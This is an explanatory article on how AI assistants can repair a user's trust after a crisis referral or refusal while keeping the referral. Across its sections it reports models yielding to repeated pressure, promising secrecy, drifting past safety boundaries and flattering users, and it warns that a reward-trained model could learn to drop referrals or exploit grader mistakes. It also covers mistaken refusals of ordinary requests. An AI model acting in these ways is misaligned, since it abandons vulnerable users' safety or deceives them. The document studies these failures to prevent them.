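| Explain the reason | "I gave it to you because you said it would be easier not to be alive." | Leaves it in place |
| Acknowledge one's own part | "I went to the number before asking you anything." | Leaves it in place if the assistant owns the delivery, not the decision |
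| Redirect the person | "Can we go back to what you said about not being alive?" | Needs care: can sound like dodging the complaint |
| Disclose one's own experience | "I was worried about you." | Needs care: may be untrue of a machine |
| Link to a pattern between the two | "You felt brushed off last Tuesday as well." | Needs care: depends on memory and can feel like surveillance |
| Link to other relationships | "Is this how it felt when your partner left?" | Needs care: a guess that may hurt |
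| Change the task or goal | "Forget the number. Let's just talk." | Can undo it |

When therapists describe their own experience, clients learn how their behavior affects another person. Nobody knows whether an assistant has any experience to report, but it can disclose facts about its situation, such as "I can't see whether you're safe."

The user wants to know whether the assistant is leaving. The word "too" seems to refer to the separation, but offering a theory about the user's relationships wouldn't answer that question. Experts advise therapists to save such remarks for a later session, and an assistant usually knows much less about the person than a therapist does.

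Asking about feelings can also irritate people when it becomes a habit. *You can't really have a relationship with them* (Cirasola, Szegedi and colleagues, 2024) follows the therapy of a 17-year-old called Morgan, who had severe depression and suicidal thoughts. Her therapist's most prominent repair strategy was to invite her thoughts and feelings. Morgan attended seven of 28 planned sessions before dropping out. One case can't establish that the questions drove her away, but the complaint in the paper's full title, that therapists "just ask you questions", is a reason not to answer every objection with another question.

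Cirasola and colleagues used the 2022 version of the 3RS and grouped explaining a task with changing it. These can have opposite effects after a crisis referral, because explaining the referral gives the person a reason to use the crisis line number, while changing the task may remove the number.

### Changing the delivery without changing the limit

Some renegotiation is harmless and even helpful. The goal of a crisis referral is to get someone in danger to a person who can help. The user can still work toward that goal by texting instead of calling, contacting a sister first, or working out an opening sentence with the assistant. The assistant changes the safety intervention itself if it stops recommending human help altogether or provides dangerous information that it had refused to give.

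Therapists can also repair a rupture without changing the task. In one approach that Muran and colleagues describe, the therapist hears the objection and explains the task better. *Testing the alliance rupture repair model on two cases* found that renegotiating tasks and goals did not lead to a successful repair in either case. Two cases are very little evidence, but they give some reason to doubt that a helper must concede something to regain trust.

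More direct evidence comes from language models. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) distinguish refusing to help people hurt themselves from refusing to engage with people in distress. They had eight models reply to about 3,200 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another model then judged whether each reply refused to engage and checked it for 29 possible faults.

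Most of the models rarely refused, but two small ones, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, failed to engage with roughly 10% to 28% of posts, depending on the model and the collection of posts. Faults were much more common than refusals, mainly because responses gave too little attention to what the person had disclosed.

Goel and colleagues tried several ways of getting the models to engage. In one, they told the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts. In another, they edited the internal activity of the two small models to suppress refusals. Both changes produced more engagement, but neither reliably made the replies safer, and some replies became riskier. A protocol developed with clinicians reduced both refusals and faults. Its instructions were to acknowledge the disclosure, check the person's immediate safety and help them reach support, with more urgency when the risk was higher.

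So making a model less likely to refuse does not teach it how to help. The study has limits, since most of the models were small, each reply answered a single post, and no one in distress read the replies. The protocol also combined several instructions, so it is unclear which made the difference.

### Three replies to the same message

The assistant in the opening exchange could respond to "so you're done with me too" by withdrawing the referral:

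> "You're right, and I'm sorry. I shouldn't have given you that number. Forget about it. I'll always be here for you."

This might feel best for the next few minutes, but it tells the user that the referral was a mistake when nothing has made them safer. It also makes a promise the assistant may not be able to keep. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, specifically rules out "I'll always be here" and gives its lowest score to replies that promise too much or encourage dependence.

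An assistant can hold off on repeating a referral for a few messages without suggesting that the user no longer needs it. In Nepal and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped a referral after the user declined it, but it still asked about the user's safety in every reply to a refusal. It recommended outside help again in 76% of conversations after the user changed the subject.

Or the assistant could repeat the referral:

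> "I'm so sorry you're feeling this way. Please call or text 988. Trained counselors are available 24 hours a day."

This is accurate and keeps the number in front of the user, but it ignores the accusation, so the user could reasonably take it as confirmation. Gemini 3.7 Flash came close to this pattern. After the scripted user declined help, it urged them to seek outside help in 99.9% of its replies and offered to continue the conversation in only 0.7%. For someone in immediate danger, this approach would still be safer than withdrawing the referral.

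A better reply keeps the referral and answers the hurt:

> "No, I'm not ending this conversation. You told me something very hard and I replied with a phone number, so I can see why that felt like being sent away. I'd still suggest using it, because you said it would sometimes be easier not to be alive, and a person there can help you stay safe in ways I can't. You can text them and keep writing to me. Are you thinking about killing yourself tonight?"

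The assistant starts by correcting the misunderstanding. It promises only that it is not ending this conversation, which it can truthfully say. If the user is close to a message limit, the assistant should mention that too. Next, it validates the hurt and admits how the referral came across, without apologizing for making it. It then explains why it made the referral and suggests texting the crisis line, so that the user does not have to choose between the crisis line and the chat.

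The last question is blunt because the assistant's next step depends on the answer. A clinician interviewed by Tang and colleagues said she asks whether a client has a plan, intends to carry it out and has the means, and becomes more concerned with each yes. If the user is about to act, the assistant should stop exploring the rupture and focus on emergency help.

Current models can combine these elements. When the scripted user declined help, GPT-5.6 Sol urged outside help in 89.5% of its replies, asked about safety in 97.4% and offered to continue the conversation in 96.8%. But it asked what made seeking help difficult in only 2.4%. Nepal and colleagues found no chatbot that kept recommending help, paid attention to safety, was clear about its limits and also asked about such difficulties.

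*Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a simulated user who had been self-harming and refused to call a crisis line because the people there would try to "fix" them. The user wanted the chatbot to understand them instead. GPT-5.5 acknowledged this wish and added, "I can understand that without agreeing that you should keep hurting yourself." It suggested that the user begin the call by saying they didn't want advice, only someone to stay with them, and mentioned that they could also text 988. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a good reply, so it doesn't show how often the model responds this way or whether a real person would send the text.

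Some obstacles call for an honest answer rather than reassurance. One user in Tang and colleagues' study feared that calling 988 could bring the police to the door. An assistant can't promise that the police won't come, but it can say that this is rare and help the user find another person to contact.

If the user had instead written "ok thanks, I'll call them", the assistant would need to find out whether they meant it without sounding suspicious. A clinician in the same study suggested asking which of two crisis services the person thinks they might use. She thought offering a choice would remind people of their agency. The question might also help the assistant recognize a polite brush-off, since someone who doesn't intend to call may struggle to answer.

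### The Compassionate Completion Standard

Ni and Yang propose a more detailed protocol, the Compassionate Completion Standard, which replaces an abrupt refusal with a gradual transition. It draws on rupture repair and on motivational interviewing, a counseling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. The table lists its ten steps and comments on how each would work alongside a crisis referral.

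| Step | Sample line or action | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the limits before any crisis | "If we ever reach a sensitive topic, I'll explain what's happening" | Lets people decide what to share |
| Notice the risk without stopping the conversation | "Let's slow down for a moment so we can stay with this safely." | Gives no help yet |
| Validate the person's feelings | "It makes sense that you'd feel overwhelmed after all you've been through." | May guess the feeling wrongly |
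| Explain the safety rule | "some of my safety rules might limit this topic" | Vague if the rule already applies |
| Offer at least two safe options | A calming exercise, a message to someone the person trusts, or planning a helpline call | Makes the helpline optional |
| Match the person's intensity in a steady tone | "Let's take this step together within what's safe for both of us." | The chatbot is not in danger |
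| Take responsibility for the limit | "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." | Only partly true |
| Plan the next step together | "Let's plan what you'll say when you reach out" | Makes the referral easier to use |
| Check that the plan works | "Does this plan work for you right now?" | A polite yes may hide withdrawal |
| Sum up and invite the person back | "When you come back, we can keep building on what's working for you." | Depends on memory and may encourage reliance |

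The gentle start could delay urgent help. If each step took one message, the helpline would first appear in the fourth message after the chatbot noticed the risk. Someone about to act may not read that far, and someone who chooses the calming exercise may never get the number. An optional helpline would also probably not meet California's referral requirement for companion chatbots.

Ni and Yang recognize that delay is dangerous and want trials to check whether the compassionate steps prolong high-risk conversations. Putting the validation, the reason and the number in one message would avoid most of this delay. Goel and colleagues' protocol puts immediate safety and crisis resources first when the risk is greatest.

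Some of the sample lines are not true of a machine. Nothing in the conversation threatens the chatbot's safety, so "safe for both of us" implies a shared risk that doesn't exist. The limits come from the chatbot's design, but the person's words triggered them. Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may not want to hear that the response has nothing to do with them. "You did nothing wrong by telling me" would address the shame more directly. These sample lines also fit poorly with Ni and Yang's recommendation that developers tell users a chatbot's supportive manner is not a feeling.

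Comforting explanations can also be false. A user in Tang and colleagues' study liked how the companion app Replika declines a subject by saying it is still learning to talk about it. If the company has decided that the app should never discuss the subject, that explanation is untrue, and the user may keep coming back to see if it has learned.

There is no direct evidence that the standard works. Explaining limits early is the step with the most support from users and clinicians, and both groups in Tang and colleagues' study wanted it. One clinician compared it to the list of side effects on a medicine label. But such a warning might lead some people never to mention suicide, as fear of coercion already does in human care.

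### When the refusal was a mistake

A mistaken refusal needs a different response, because there is no limit worth keeping. One chatbot told a man chatting about alcohol and aging that it couldn't give medical advice. The best repair would have been to admit the mistake and continue the conversation. A long discussion of his feelings about the refusal would only have delayed that.

Mistaken refusals aren't always easy to identify, because people also object to correct ones. Asking a question before refusing can prevent some mistakes. The same man suggested that a chatbot could say what it thinks he means and ask if that's right.

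A question can also uncover a need that the assistant can meet while still refusing the request. In one scenario that Tang and colleagues showed to clinicians, someone asked where to find meth. A clinician said she would ask what the person hoped to get from it, and imagined that a landlord might have offered to overlook the rent in exchange for the drug. An assistant should still not say where to find meth, but it could help with the rent.

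A workable rule is that the assistant reconsiders a refused request only when new information changes what the person is asking for or how dangerous an answer would be. Distress, anger and repetition are reasons to answer more kindly, and sometimes to worry more about the person, but they don't make the requested information any safer. ChatGPT broke this rule if it wrote Sophie Rottenberg's suicide note merely because she asked a third time.

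A user can give a new reason for asking without giving new information in this sense. In a test described in *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026), Qwen3-8B declined to judge whether a user had a mental disorder and recommended a medical assessment. It complied after the user offered several new purposes for the request, though none of them made the model better able to diagnose someone from a chat. When an assistant can't check a claim, it also has to consider how much harm its answer could do if the claim is false.

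The rule is hard to apply when a user's reply contains both good information and pressure. Suppose a user has spent months writing a novel with an assistant. Last week, the user mentioned not wanting to be alive. Tonight they ask for help with a chapter in which the main character kills herself, and the assistant refuses and refers them to 988. The user replies, "You've read the other eleven chapters. Stop treating me like a patient."

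The eleven chapters are evidence that the request is about the novel, but someone can be writing a novel and thinking about suicide at the same time. The assistant should admit that refusing the whole chapter was a mistake and offer to work on the characters, the dialogue and the aftermath. It should still leave out details of the method and ask about last week. It shouldn't apologize for that question, even if the user resents it. It is harder to know whether working on this scene tonight would help or harm the user, and a clinician who knew them might suggest starting with a different chapter.

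### How a repair can go wrong

After saying "I can see why that hurt," an assistant may explain the referral, which is repair, or agree with whatever the user says next, which is sycophancy. Models have often given in too easily. In *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), about half of the models refused fewer than half of the direct high-risk requests, and GPT-4o-mini refused only 36%. The test included older and smaller models, so these figures don't describe the best current ones.

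Safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, 2026) tested three leading models in extended mental health dialogues. The models crossed a safety boundary after 9.2 turns on average when the messages followed a fixed sequence, and after 4.6 when the simulated user adapted to their replies. They did so most often by promising certainty or zero risk. Cheng attributes the drift to the models' attempts to comfort the user, which makes it especially relevant to repair.

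Promising secrecy is a particularly harmful way to comfort a user, because the company may break the promise. *When Support Crosses the Line* describes a model that said it had a responsibility to protect a user in danger, and that this might require professional help. Under emotional pressure, it then promised not to tell the user's parents.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a model's safety on the first turn does not reliably predict its behavior in long conversations. This is a problem for repair because people who feel rejected often need several messages to say so, and each message is another chance for the assistant to weaken the limit it set. The assistant could guard against this by reassessing the limit each time based on the current danger, rather than on how many times the user has objected.

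Apologies can also undermine the intervention, though less obviously. If an assistant apologizes for giving a crisis line's number and later has to recommend the line again because the risk has risen, the user can cite the apology as a reason not to listen.

Warmth can be risky even when the assistant keeps the referral. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that validation keeps people using chatbots, and that it can do more to bring them back for another conversation than to support their long-term well-being. Some participants asked their chatbots to push back or present both sides of an issue. But even people who recognized blatant sycophancy were drawn to it, so warning users about it may not be enough.

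A company may therefore find it hard to tell a successful repair from successful retention, because the user stays and feels better in both cases. A more informative measure would be whether the repair made it easier for the user to turn to someone else. The chatbots that dropped their referrals soonest and cast themselves as the user's support in tests by Nepal and colleagues might have scored well on a measure of rapport.

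A user's attachment to the assistant could also help get them to follow a referral. A clinician in Tang and colleagues' study suggested that an assistant could ask later whom the person had called, because people don't like to disappoint someone they have a meaningful relationship with. This might work, and human helpers follow up in similar ways. But it relies on the user feeling answerable to a machine, and someone who hasn't called may lie or stay away to avoid admitting it. The assistant could follow up without relying on guilt by asking, "Did you get a chance to text them, or did something get in the way?"

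### The clinicians' case for simply referring

Several clinicians would prefer that an assistant attempt none of this. One clinician, interviewed by Tang and colleagues, cited the principle of doing no harm. She thought a chatbot should defer to human professionals because nobody can predict what it will say or how a person in crisis will take it. She said any reply might upset someone, and she saw no other reliable way to keep the reply ethical. Another clinician argued that a trained professional sitting in front of a person can discern their mood, but AI cannot.

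The argument for a short, fixed referral is strong. A company can have experts check the wording in advance, which isn't possible for every sentence a model might improvise. Repair is also unproven in this setting, and even trained therapists sometimes make a rupture worse by exploring it. When someone is about to act, a short and direct referral is probably better than a sensitive conversation about how the referral felt.

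The argument is weaker once the person has declined a referral. People with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, as Nepal and colleagues note, so an assistant should expect some of those in most danger to decline. When they do, the assistant can't simply defer to a professional, because none is there, and it still has to respond to the person.

The clinician who compared a bare referral to hanging up recognized that it can do harm too. The fixed wording has not kept a user safe if they close the chat feeling that even a machine wants to be rid of them.

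Referral and repair are also compatible. Some experts in Lee and colleagues' study listed referral to a different level of care as one of the ways they respond to a rupture. Clinicians and users in Tang and colleagues' study imagined AI as triage or first aid that would help a little and then get the person to someone better qualified. For the user who wrote "so you're done with me too", that might mean helping them write the first text to 988 and staying in the conversation while they wait for an answer.

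## How could a model be trained to repair, and how would one test it?

A model could practice repair in simulated conversations, earning rewards only while the safety intervention stays in place. One simulator already produces ruptures and repairs, and developers have already trained models on rewards that combine safety with other goals. But none of the developers discussed here reports training a model to repair trust after a refusal or a crisis referral. Simulations can't show whether a repair helps anyone, so the last step would have to be a trial with real users.

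### How ALLY simulates a rupture

The closest thing to a place to practice repair is ALLY, a simulator that researchers at the National University of Singapore and Carnegie Mellon University described in *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (November 2026). Language models play both the client and the counselor in a CBT session, and fixed rules determine how the alliance between them changes. One simulated client is Laura, a daycare worker who forgot to bring a movie she had promised the children and now thinks she is the worst instructor there.

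A session with repair works like this:

1. Before the session, ALLY works out what the client fears from a helper and which counselor moves would set off that fear. Laura fears that a helper will try to improve her work when she wants help with her self-criticism. An exercise will hurt her if the counselor presents it as a way to become a better instructor, but not if the counselor offers it as a way to look at how she judges herself.
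2. After each counselor message, a model that knows these triggers judges whether the message touched one, and this changes a hidden alliance state. A partial hit causes a minor rupture. A clear hit, or any further hit during a minor rupture, causes a major one. In a minor rupture, the client answers less fully. In a major one, the client stops doing the work.
3. An observer on the counselor's side looks for signs of strain. It sees only the dialogue and never the hidden state. Before deciding, it has to quote evidence and consider another explanation.
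4. The counselor answers a minor rupture with a one-turn check-in. A major rupture calls for four steps: draw attention to the change, explore what felt difficult, admit the counselor's part in it, and agree on how to continue.
5. After a full repair, ALLY records what the client asked for and revises the rest of the session plan if necessary.

In Laura's session, the counselor starts an exercise about her job and asks which part of it she wants to look at. "I don't know. Maybe planning activities," she replies. The hidden state has moved to a minor rupture, but the observer does not detect it. The counselor then asks what good planning looks like, and she answers, "Never mind. I'm probably just bad at this anyway."

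This time the observer detects a major rupture. The counselor asks how the exercise felt, and Laura says the conversation turned to doing her job better. The counselor admits steering it there. Laura asks to go back slowly to the day of the movie and asks the counselor to check with her before changing direction. ALLY keeps the exercise but rewrites its next four goals around her self-criticism.

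### How well the simulated repairs work

Across 228 sessions, the observer detected 57 of 59 major ruptures and 95 of 117 minor ones within two turns. It raised 29 false alarms in 5,635 turns outside ruptures. The counselor resolved nearly all the major ruptures and still completed the planned work in 223 of the 228 sessions.

Another model call rated the counselor's skill on a standard 0-to-6 scale for cognitive therapy. On a subset of 100 client profiles, the average fell from 4.84 to 4.22 when the researchers removed repair, but only to 4.66 when they kept repair and stopped revising the plan. Some of the larger drop follows from ALLY's rules, because a client in a major rupture won't do the work until the counselor addresses what happened. The same model also played the client, counselor and rater, although a rater from a different model family agreed that ALLY's sessions were better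 than those in five other collections of simulated counseling.

Human experts were more reserved. Twenty licensed therapists rated 20 episodes, with five judging each. On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings ranged from 3.52 for the choice and timing of repair strategies to 3.72 for how plausible the client's reaction was. Only 53% of the ratings of the repair strategies were 4 or 5.

ALLY improves on Lee and colleagues' tests of single replies because its simulated client can respond to an attempted repair. But the team didn't train a model on these sessions or test the counselor with real clients. The detection figures also use ALLY's hidden state as the right answer, so they cover only the ruptures that ALLY creates.

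### How many alarms would be false?

ALLY's observer raised a false alarm in about 0.5% of the turns outside ruptures. That rate is low, but the share of its alarms that are correct also depends on how common ruptures are. ALLY's sessions had about one rupture for every 32 turns outside ruptures. The observer raised 152 correct alarms and 29 false ones, so about 84% of its alarms were correct.

Suppose ruptures were ten times rarer and the observer worked just as well. It would make about 15 correct detections and still raise about 29 false alarms, so only about 34% of its alarms would be correct, and the rest would lead to repair messages that users didn't need. This calculation is rough because ALLY counts detections by rupture and false alarms by turn, but it shows why an observer that does well in a simulator can annoy users of an assistant that mostly helps with tasks such as recipes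 and spreadsheets.

An assistant could avoid much of the problem by looking for ruptures only right after a refusal or referral, when they are probably far more common. Suppose that one in five users felt rejected at that point, and the observer caught 86% of them, as it did in ALLY. If it also wrongly flagged about 22% of the other users, half of its alarms would be false. But the real false-alarm rate might be high, because a reply like "ok thanks, I'll call them" is harder to interpret than anything Laura said.

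The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the assistant does next. A short question such as "Did that help, or did it miss the point?" would do little harm to someone who was satisfied, but a four-step exploration of their feelings about the assistant would irritate them. This is why ALLY's graded response makes sense.

### Simulating a safety intervention

In ALLY, ruptures come from ordinary parts of therapy, such as asking for details, setting homework and questioning a belief. A version for crisis conversations would need triggers such as refusals, crisis referrals and alerts to other people, with a hurtful and a safer way to deliver each. For the user in the opening exchange, the hurtful way might be to give the number before asking anything, and the safer way to respond to the disclosure first.

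The rules for ending a rupture would have to change too. In ALLY, a major rupture can end when someone puts the hurt into words and the counselor responds in the opposite way to what the client feared. It can also end when the counselor "bypasses" the trigger by dropping the move that hurt or doing it in the safer way. A counselor can drop a homework exercise, but shouldn't drop a crisis referral. Only one of the 55 major ruptures that ALLY's counselor resolved ended through bypass alone, but that counselor wasn't trained to maximize repairs. A model trained to do so could learn to rely on bypass.

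A crisis simulator should therefore count it as repair when the model delivers an intervention more gently, but not when the model withdraws it. To tell the difference, the simulator would need a record of which parts of the intervention the model must keep.

The simulation should track a user's danger as a hidden state separate from the alliance, because someone can feel close to the assistant and be about to act, or feel insulted and be safe. It should include some users who were never at risk, so that the model also learns to admit a mistaken refusal. Others should thank the assistant sincerely, because if every simulated user who received a referral felt rejected, the model would learn to apologize to everyone.

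ALLY's clients also always reply. A crisis simulator should let users leave and come back the next day. It should also include users who stay hurt after a good reply. Otherwise, a model might learn that enough warmth always works.

ALLY has a safety check that rejects drafts in which the counselor mishandles a severe crisis, gives harmful guidance or is abusive. This check might not catch a counselor who gradually backs away from a referral over several polite messages. It also blocks clients from giving details about self-harm or suicide. This restriction is sensible in simulated CBT, but clinicians would have to decide how much detail a crisis simulator needs.

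*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated patients who reveal important facts only after the interviewer has built rapport and asked the right questions. A crisis simulator could likewise include a user who says "so you're done with me too" and reveals a plan for tonight only if the assistant responds well. Repair would then help the assistant discover the danger, so rewarding repair would not conflict with rewarding safety.

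### Learning from expert examples

The simplest way to train a model is to show it good replies and adjust it to produce similar ones. For repair, clinicians could write replies that acknowledge the hurt and keep the referral. In 2025, more than 170 clinicians did related work for OpenAI by writing ideal responses to mental health messages, analyzing the model's answers or rating their safety.

OpenAI turned its policies into detailed guides to good and bad answers and trained the model to follow them. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. On conversations showing emotional reliance on ChatGPT, the score rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI does not report how much of this improvement came from the clinicians' examples.

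OpenAI teaches its models to encourage people who prefer talking to AI to value their relationships with other humans. That is good advice, but it resembles the message that the user in the opening exchange took as rejection. A model could therefore score 97% on a test of how it handles emotional reliance and still hurt some of the people it encourages to turn to others.

A practical weakness of examples is that experts usually write them for conversations that have gone well so far, while a repair begins after the model has said something that hurt the user. They should therefore include conversations in which the assistant has already been abrupt, misunderstood the user or promised too much.

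### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to choose the better of two replies than to write a good one. Developers can collect these choices and train a model to write replies more like the preferred ones. Anthropic trains Claude for conversations about suicide partly on human preference data and partly on data based on its own ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts.

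Comparisons can also come from a tournament between models. *PsychePass* (2026) has models counsel scripted clients who test particular skills at set points in the conversation. It then compares the models in a tournament and uses the results as training rewards. A tournament for repair could have every model respond to the same hurt user.

When a model is trained by comparing replies, what it learns depends on which replies are marked as worse. Chen, Shen and Tang studied this in *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), which looks at motivational interviewing, where a counselor should neither argue with a reluctant client nor give up on the goal of change. They scored replies separately for keeping the goal in view and for respecting the client's position. A crisis assistant faces a similar problem when a user rejects a referral.

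Three small open models were trained on pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as worse. When the worse replies were too pushy, all three models became worse at keeping the goal in view, and only two became more respectful. When the worse replies gave in too easily, little changed, because these models rarely gave in before training. So training a model only to avoid coldness could weaken its referrals, and the developer might not notice without measuring respect and attention to the goal separately.

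A simple instruction in the prompt made the models' replies more respectful without weakening the goal. Developers could easily try this before retraining a model. The models were small and the conversations were about changes such as drinking less, so larger models in crisis conversations might behave differently.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025) gives a broader warning in its title. Anthropic reported a similar trade-off in late 2025, after asking its models to continue old conversations that might have contained sycophantic replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 37% of cases and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic thinks Haiku did better because its training emphasized pushing back, which users can find excessive.

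### Learning from a scored checklist

In reinforcement learning, a model generates replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The grader is often another model with a written list of criteria, or rubric. This method suits repair because the rubric can cover a whole conversation, including how a simulated user responds.

Schmidgall and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, used it to train a small version of Gemini on simulated psychiatric interviews. The trained model underestimated urgent danger in 12.9% of 256 cases designed to provoke mistakes, compared with 30.5% for the original.

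They then asked 32 psychiatrists to play patients in conversations with both versions, without telling them which was which. Other psychiatrists gave the trained model the higher score in 76.7% of the 60 matched pairs. It improved significantly on 17 of 18 clinical skills, all except fostering the relationship. But the psychiatrists playing patients said the trained model built rapport in 76% of conversations, compared with 56% for the original.

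This kind of training can make a model safer, and the improvement can carry over from simulated patients to people, though these people were acting. It is less clear whether the training builds an alliance. The trained model also took a median of 60 turns, compared with eight for the original. Some of its advantage may come from asking many more questions, and a person in crisis may not stay that long.

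OpenAI's method for safe completions is the closest to what repair would need. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a limited but safe answer, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, one grader scores the reply's safety and another scores its helpfulness. A refusal can score high on helpfulness if it is open about its reasons and supports the user's well-being. The reward is the product of the two scores.

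In a controlled comparison, human reviewers judged 90% of this model's replies safe, compared with 87% for a similar model trained to refuse. They found this model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. This model's mistakes also tended to be less dangerous.

These tests covered crime, sexual content, hate and private information, but not suicide. The graders saw only the prompt and the reply, so they could not tell whether a user felt rejected afterward. OpenAI has since extended the approach to danger that builds up over time. In May 2026, it reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not report whether the added caution hurt users or whether the model repaired the relationship when it did.

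### A reward for repair

How the safety and repair scores are combined matters. Suppose a grader gives each reply a safety score S, which is 1 if the reply keeps the referral and 0 if it withdraws it, and a repair score Q, which ranges from 0 for ignoring the hurt to 1 for responding to it very well. A company worried about coldness might give repair extra weight and use S + 1.5Q as the reward.

| Reply | S | Q | S + 1.5Q | S × Q | S × (1 + Q) |
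|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, keeps the referral | 1 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Warm, withdraws the referral | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm, half withdraws it | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ignores the hurt, keeps the referral | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Warm, keeps the referral | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If the scores are added, the warm reply that withdraws the referral gets 1.5 and the cold reply that keeps it gets 1.3. Training on these sums would favor the warm reply until the model learned to be warm while keeping the referral. If the scores are multiplied instead, the cold reply gets 0.2 and the warm one gets 0, because warmth can't make up for a safety score of 0.

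The gate can favor a less safe reply when safety scores can fall between 0 and 1. A warm reply that partly withdraws the referral, perhaps by saying that the number is there but the user probably doesn't need it, gets 0.5, more than twice the cold reply's score. *PERM* (2026), a method for training empathetic models, uses a harmonic mean, an average that low scores pull down sharply. The harmonic mean has the same problem here, giving 0.67 to the warm reply and 0.33 to the cold one.

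Multiplication also gives 0 both to a reply that keeps the referral but ignores the hurt and to one that withdraws the referral, though the two are far from equal for someone in immediate danger. Using S × (1 + Q) would fix this, because a fully safe reply always scores at least 1 and repair can double that. The half-withdrawal then scores below the cold reply. However, this formula gives a weaker push toward repair, since the cold reply already gets 60% of the maximum score.

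No formula can correct a grader that makes mistakes. Suppose the grader wrongly gives full marks for safety to some of the warm replies that withdraw the referral. With S × Q, these warm replies score as high on average as the cold one if the grader makes this mistake on just one in five of them. With S × (1 + Q), it would have to make the mistake on three in five. Training tends to make such errors more common because it reinforces the replies that the grader wrongly marks as safe.

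The grader also has to judge whether the limit was right. If S only measures whether the assistant stuck to its refusal, a model will earn full marks for defending a mistaken refusal. S should be high when the assistant corrects such a mistake. In a long conversation, the safety score should come from the worst reply, not the average, since nine safe replies and one dangerous reply would average 0.9.

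Q is even easier to get wrong, because sycophantic replies will score well if it measures how pleased the user seems. A better rubric would check whether the assistant understood the complaint, told the truth about what it could do and made it easier for the user to reach another person. In a simulator, the grader could also check whether the user became more open about the danger.

### Tests before a trial

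A company could test repair on simulated users before any real person used the new model. The simulated users and graders should come from different model families than the one in training, so that the model can't succeed just by learning their habits. Some cases should contain no rupture, and in others the right repair should be to withdraw a mistaken refusal.

A test of repair could start mid-conversation, just after a clumsy referral and the user's angry or overly polite answer. Anthropic's stress test uses a similar method. It has a newer model continue real conversations in which users of older Claude models talked about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm. This is hard because the newer model reads the earlier replies as its own. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1.

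The test should report safety and repair as separate scores. The safety part could follow the test in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which uses simulated users who vary in how much danger they are in and how much they disclose. In that test, a model's safety ratings agreed well with clinicians' consensus (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement seemed weaker when users were at lower risk or disclosed less, so human reviewers should focus on those cases.

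Requiring model graders to quote their evidence can make them more reliable. In a study by Chen and colleagues, two model graders often disagreed about whether a counselor had kept the goal in view. When each grader had to quote the words that kept it in view, agreement rose from 0.33 to 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A rubric for crisis conversations could likewise require graders to quote the words that keep the referral in place.

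The repair half could check for the pattern that Judd and colleagues found, in which a model became less likely to invite the user to say more as signs of danger accumulated. Ideally, the model would keep inviting the user to talk while becoming more direct about getting help. Actors or clinicians could then play the users, as in the Google DeepMind study, to reveal problems that don't appear with simulated users.

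### A trial that changes only the repair

A trial has to separate the effect of repair from the effect of the safety intervention. Everyone should therefore get the same referral, and only the assistant's response to the user's reaction should differ. One group would get the assistant's usual response, and the other would get an attempt at repair. Both groups could see the crisis line's details throughout, in a panel the assistant could not remove.

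An earlier trial shows that this is feasible. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied 1,580 users of Koko, a peer-support app, whose posts suggested a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis services. Koko then asked a randomly chosen half how likely they were to use them. Those who said they were unlikely to could select a reason and read a short response to it. People who feared a visit from the police, for example, could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

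Among users who answered a follow-up survey several hours later, 48.9% of the group with the extra messages said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as not having used one, the figures are 20.5% and 16.1%. This is some of the best evidence that what an app says after a referral can affect whether people follow it. But only 41% answered the survey, nobody checked their answers, and one of the researchers had co-founded Koko.

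A Dutch trial of a similar idea had a less encouraging result. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited visitors to a helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little interest in contacting the helpline. Some got a message that addressed their reason for not wanting to contact it, and others got general advice. People who got the tailored message were more satisfied and said they were more likely to contact the helpline later. But only 33.1% of them clicked the link to the helpline at the end, compared with 35.7% of those who got general advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

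That trial would have looked like a success if it had measured only satisfaction and intentions. A trial of repair needs outcome measures that are less likely to make a failed method look successful.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with human help | Use of a crisis link, plus a follow-up question about friends, relatives and clinicians | A user may feel better and still tell nobody |
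| Later disclosure | A check-in by the assistant and a separate confidential survey a few weeks later | A user may return but hide suicidal thoughts |
| Safety lapses | Clinicians read the conversations without knowing which group they came from | Repair may weaken the referral |
| Liking and return visits | Ratings and usage records | Both can rise because of dependence |

A user who stops mentioning suicide to the assistant may have recovered or may be hiding suicidal thoughts. Testers would therefore need to measure later disclosure both in conversations with the assistant and in the survey. Comparing the two would help to distinguish recovery from concealment.

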